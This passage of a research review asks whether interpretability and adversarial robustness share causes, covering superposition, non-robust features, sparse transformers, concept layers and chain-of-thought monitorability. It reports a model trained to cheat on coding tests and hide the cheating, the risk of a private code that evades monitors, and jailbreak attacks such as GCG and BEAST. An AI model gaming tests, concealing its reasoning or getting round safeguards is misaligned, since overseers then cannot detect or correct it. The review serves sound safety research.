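The effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on the task and the size of the network. If superposition caused brittleness, the training should always reduce superposition. In small networks, it raised the number of effective features to as much as double when there were two classes of image to separate, but cut the number by up to 60% when there were ten. Among single-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, those with 8 to 32 neurons lost features and those with 128 to 512 gained them. Wider versions of ResNet-18 also tended to gain more features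 on CIFAR-10.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features to resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 had to separate the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and so probably had little spare capacity. But the two teams used different measures, and both measures depend on how well an autoencoder finds a network's real features. An increase in effective features doesn't show that harmful overlap increased, since the network may have arranged its features more safely. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed this research, conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unclear how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

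### Do features outgrow dimensions?

Few researchers have measured superposition in models of different sizes. The widest comparison is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). "Robust" in the title refers to how regularly language models' prediction error falls as they grow, not to resistance to attacks. In the models compared, the average squared overlap between token vectors in the output layer fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width.

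This sounds like good news for larger models, but it says little about the attacker's advantage. An attacker can add up many small overlaps, so the total matters more than the average. For evenly spread features, the average squared overlap is

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m whenever there are far more features than dimensions, however many there are. The average therefore falls in wider models even if the total rises.

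The invented example below starts with a model that has 100,000 features and 1,000 dimensions. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the Chinchilla family of language models, the number of parameters grew roughly as the width (the number of dimensions) to the power 2.5. At that rate, a model with ten times the parameters has about 2,500 dimensions. The table shows what happens if the number of features stays the same, grows 2.5 times or grows tenfold.

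| Model | Features | Average squared overlap | Attacker's advantage, √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 0.0010 | 10 |
| Larger, same features | 100,000 | 0.0004 | 6 |
| Larger, 2.5 times the features | 250,000 | 0.0004 | 10 |
| Larger, ten times the features | 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 20 |

All three larger models have the same average overlap, but the attacker's advantage falls in one, stays level in another and doubles in the third. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, and a vocabulary doesn't have to grow with the model, so their measurements resemble the second row. The number of features inside a model can grow with its size, because a larger model can learn about more things.

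Nobody knows which row best describes those features. Larger models need larger autoencoder dictionaries, which suggests that they have more features, but dictionary size isn't a count of features. Bereska and colleagues applied their measure to only one language model, Pythia-70M, so their results can't show a trend with size. Liu and colleagues also observe that above about 70 billion parameters, developers seem to add layers more than they widen them. Overlap would increase if each layer had to store more features, but the added layers might store some of those features instead.

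Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to persist in large models because there are always many rare but useful things to represent. They also note that larger models tend to be slightly more robust. This is hard to explain if the number of features grows faster than the number of dimensions and overlap between features is the main cause of brittleness. At least one of those assumptions is probably wrong, or some other benefit of size outweighs the extra overlap.

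The hypothesis also fits some attacks much better than others. All the experiments above made small numerical changes to the inputs of toy networks or image classifiers. A jailbreak may succeed because the model misjudges the request, even if it represents every feature correctly. Overlapping features might help explain why a string of apparently random tokens can make a model less likely to refuse, but these experiments didn't test that.

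## Can training fix one problem without the other?

Training can probably make a network easier to understand without making it harder to attack. The reverse is less clear, because training a network to resist attacks also seems to make it somewhat easier to understand. Few researchers have measured both properties after the same change in training.

We might expect opacity and brittleness to be linked, because both may result from what ordinary training leaves out. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Ordinary training lowers the average error on ordinary examples. It does not reward a network for using a method that people could follow, or for handling inputs that only an adversary would choose.

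### Average error and worst-case error

Let θ stand for a network's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The two kinds of training look for different parameters:

Ordinary training: minimise over θ the average of L(θ; x, y)

Adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y)]

Here δ is any change the attacker may make to the input, and "max" picks the most damaging one. Adversarial training still averages over examples and covers only the allowed changes, so a network could score well but fail on some images or under another kind of attack.

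Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use these formulas to explain why classifiers are brittle. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (y = +1) from dogs (y = −1) and can use two patterns, each of which gives a positive number for most cats and a negative one for most dogs. Multiplying that number by y and averaging over the images shows how useful the pattern is. These figures are invented:

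| Pattern | Usefulness | Largest shift an attacker can cause | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine texture | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.2 |

Ordinary training gives the texture more weight because the texture predicts the label better. Under attack, the texture points to the wrong animal, so adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on it. Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of feature useful but non-robust.

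Neither formula contains a term for readability, but adversarial training seems to improve it in some cases as a side effect. Synthetic images explained the units of a robust ResNet-50 better than those of an ordinary one, and adversarial training reduced superposition in toy networks. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an informal explanation, that ordinary training keeps interference between features low on average, while adversarial training lowers the worst interference an attacker could cause.

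### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a dog and changed its pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. The picture would still look like a dog to a person, but the researchers labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

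The wrong labels were assigned in two ways. In one version, each image got a random label. In the other, the label depended on the image's original class, so every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship".

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
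| Altered images, labels fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned the visible shapes in that training set would call every real dog a cat and do worse than guessing. The tiny pixel changes must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats. The random version is slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh found in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) that small changes can also carry a little robust information, which a network could learn from when the labels are random.

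Ilyas and colleagues also did the opposite, building a training set that mostly contained features a robust classifier used. They adjusted unrelated images until each one activated the classifier's last hidden layer in much the same way as a chosen training image did. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way was fairly robust, even though its training included no attacks. So ordinary training doesn't always produce brittle networks, but it does when the data contains useful patterns that an attacker can easily reverse.

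This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that didn't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them with wrong labels learned nothing useful. Nakkiran calls these plain bugs. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also learned to classify ordinary images. Wrong labels can apparently carry real information even when the images are unaltered, which makes the original result less distinctive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all.

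Gorton and Lewis interpret the mislabelled images differently. They think an attack activates a mixture of useful but overlapping features inside the network, and that a new network can learn from this mixture. If so, the experiment is compatible with superposition causing brittleness. Ilyas and colleagues accept that brittleness may have other causes, but argue that it will remain as long as nothing discourages networks from using non-robust features.

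Ilyas and colleagues also link brittleness to opacity. If a classifier relies partly on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers will be easy to understand but incomplete. They conclude that inspecting such a network after training can't produce explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to how it works. Developers would have to build into the training human preferences about which patterns the network should use. This argument is persuasive for image classifiers, but the experiments don't show how much of a language model's opacity has the same source.

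### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests another fault in ordinary training, which is that it may produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network learns one concept several times in disconnected pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be separate interfere with each other. The paper compares such representations to messy code in which someone has copied the same function into many files.

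Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Users picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and the software made altered copies of the networks behind them. After many generations, one of these networks produced an image of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train a second network, with the same arrangement of neurons, to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Each neuron's response to every possible input also forms a picture, so the researchers could see how each network built up its skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull didn't match until the output layer.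 Changing single parameters in the bred network could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

The evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This could be because GPT-3 had learned to count separately for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have learned a single method, or may just have had enough separate methods to cover more cases.

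That leaves the effect of scale unknown. More data might eventually lead a network to merge its duplicate methods, or it might lead the network to add more. The experiment used tiny networks that each drew one picture, and the paper covers only two other Picbreeder images in similar depth. The bred network may also be tidier because it grew from a simpler one. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that superposition probably results from fractured and entangled circuits.

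### A shared cause, a shared cure or neither

Three claims about the two problems are easy to confuse:

- A shared cause is something that produces both problems, such as superposition or reliance on non-robust features.
- A shared cure is a change that reduces both, perhaps through separate mechanisms.
- Independence means that a developer can reduce one problem and leave the other as it was.

If networks are hard to understand and easy to attack because ordinary training aims for neither readability nor robustness, the two problems share a cause only in a weak sense. A school that teaches neither swimming nor French leaves its students lacking both, but adding swimming lessons won't improve their French. Similarly, training a network to have readable circuits needn't protect it against attacks.

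The skull networks show why opacity and brittleness can be independent in principle, although Kumar and colleagues don't discuss them in this way. Brittleness depends only on which output a network gives for each input. The two networks give practically the same output for every input, so no change to the input could fool one and not the other, yet one is far easier to read. Two language models could likewise answer every prompt identically, including jailbreaks, and differ enormously in opacity. Whether the two problems are independent in practice depends on what happens when developers train a network to fix one of them.

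### Training with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train language models with simple circuits. After every training step, they set all but the largest parameters in each part of the model to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread its work across the network.

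The researchers trained the models on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with a similar prediction error. The circuit for closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark needed only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

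When Gao and colleagues increased the total number of parameters but kept the number of nonzero ones fixed, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. A larger model of this kind has more places where connections could go and fewer connections per neuron. But at a fixed total size, a sparser model is easier to interpret and less capable.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable, and they don't expect such models to ever match the leading ones.

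Even these models are mostly unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single parameters, had a language model describe when each one mattered, and tested the descriptions on new text. About 15% of the nonzero parameters they sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model had a description that held up reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

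Gao and colleagues didn't systematically measure robustness, but one of their circuits shows that a readable model can be easy to fool. The circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. With made-up numbers, two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.075 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

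The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. The long-list attack also worked on ordinary models of similar capability, so sparse training had made this weakness visible without removing it. Knowing about the weakness could help a developer repair the model or help an attacker find more inputs that make it fail.

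### Building concepts into the model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, describes a less expensive approach. The team compiled more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to pass its results through a layer of these concepts just before choosing its output. Each possible output token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the named concepts and a remainder that the list doesn't cover.

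The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. In smaller models, whose training compute varied by a factor of up to about 1,000, adding the layer slightly reduced performance, and the loss didn't grow with scale. The larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on named concepts than on the remainder. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

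This is the most encouraging evidence that developers can make larger models more readable, although the measurements apply to the concept layer the team built. The exact sum explains only the last step. The earlier layers contain most of the parameters, and it is much harder to trace how they determine which concepts are active.

The paper has no section on resistance to attacks. The concept layer could help a defender notice that a prompt had activated a dangerous concept. But it also lets anyone who can run the model on their own hardware amplify or suppress a concept with a simple edit, which they could use to weaken the model's safeguards.

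### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers can also train the chain of thought itself. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) starts from the premise that ordinary training shapes written reasoning to help the model reach a good answer, so that reasoning needn't preserve the information an observer wants. This is much like the diagnosis for neurons and circuits.

The researchers added a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and outputs. If P is the probability of an output after its own reasoning, and A is its average probability after all the sampled chains, the reward is

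ln(P/A)

divided by the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains and a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% after each of the others. The average is 35% and the reward is about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning wouldn't help anyone predict it. A penalty discourages the model from changing what a given chain of thought leads to, so that it can't easily invent a private code.

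In one test, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in reasoning length. In another, they started with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tests and hide the cheating. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

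*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three other training methods generally improved monitorability too, but it also showed how easy it is to overestimate the gain. Suppose a hint raises the share of answers that match it from 20% to 50%. If the hint caused exactly 60% of the matching answers and the rest would have occurred anyway, a monitor that flags 60% of all matching answers may have caught every answer the hint caused or only a third of them. In one test, the score based on the optimistic assumption rose by 12.45 points after training, while the score based on the pessimistic one fell by 6.22.

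Both papers are about what an observer can learn from a model, and neither shows that jailbreaks or prompt injections work less often. *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls its gains "robust" because even the least informative chains of thought improved, not because the model became harder to attack. A model could explain clearly that it is following a planted instruction and still follow it. The explanation would help a developer whose monitor can stop the action in time.

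### Studies that measured attacks

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) is the most direct test of whether readable models are harder to attack. It compares networks that rate the emotions in film music. The interpretable network first estimates seven qualities that musicians can recognise, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, then rates the emotions using a weighted sum of these estimates. Small changes to the audio harmed this network much less than they harmed an ordinary one. It was about as robust as adversarially trained networks, although it had never trained on an attack.

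A narrow layer alone didn't produce this benefit, because a network with the same seven-neuron layer but no training on musical qualities was as fragile as the ordinary one. However, the interpretable network also learned from 5,000 labelled clips, while the others learned only from the 360 clips with emotion labels. The extra data may have made it more robust even if the layer had not been interpretable. The interpretable network's ratings of unaltered music were also slightly less accurate than the ordinary network's.

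Two other studies suggest that sparsity may help. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed 80% of the parameters from image classifiers to help them handle unfamiliar kinds of picture. On two datasets, the sparse classifiers resisted attacks better than the full ones at nearly every attack strength. The study didn't measure whether the sparse classifiers were easier to understand. It removed parameters that respond strongly to differences between kinds of picture, so the benefit may not extend to Gao and colleagues' models, which keep the largest parameters.

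Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, took language models of 2 billion to 70 billion parameters and, without retraining them, replaced the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Across six models, the median share of harmful requests that succeeded with the GCG attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, even though the attacker could take the autoencoder into account. With the BEAST attack, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

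Autoencoders protected models better when fewer features were active. When the autoencoder for one Gemma 2 model used about 11 features at a time, 0.9% of the attacks designed for the unmodified model worked, compared with 21.2% when it used 310. But an autoencoder also loses information, which can disrupt a delicate attack string and harm ordinary performance. To show that readable features provide the protection, researchers would have to compare the autoencoder with a reconstruction that loses as much information but has features nobody can interpret.

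*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) comes closest to training for both goals. It used probes on a model's activations to guide the safety training of a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose trained refusals had been removed. Training with the best probe made this version more resistant than the original Llama model to GCG and to attacks that write the start of the model's reply. But the attacks weren't designed to get around the probes, and the paper cites earlier work in which attackers defeated similar defences by targeting them directly.

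These results make it plausible that one training method could fix both problems, but they don't establish that the problems have the same cause. Gao and colleagues have published the parameters of their sparse models, so other researchers could compare how well they and ordinary models with the same prediction error resist attacks. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show whether simpler circuits also make a model harder to fool, and whether any benefit grows with the model.
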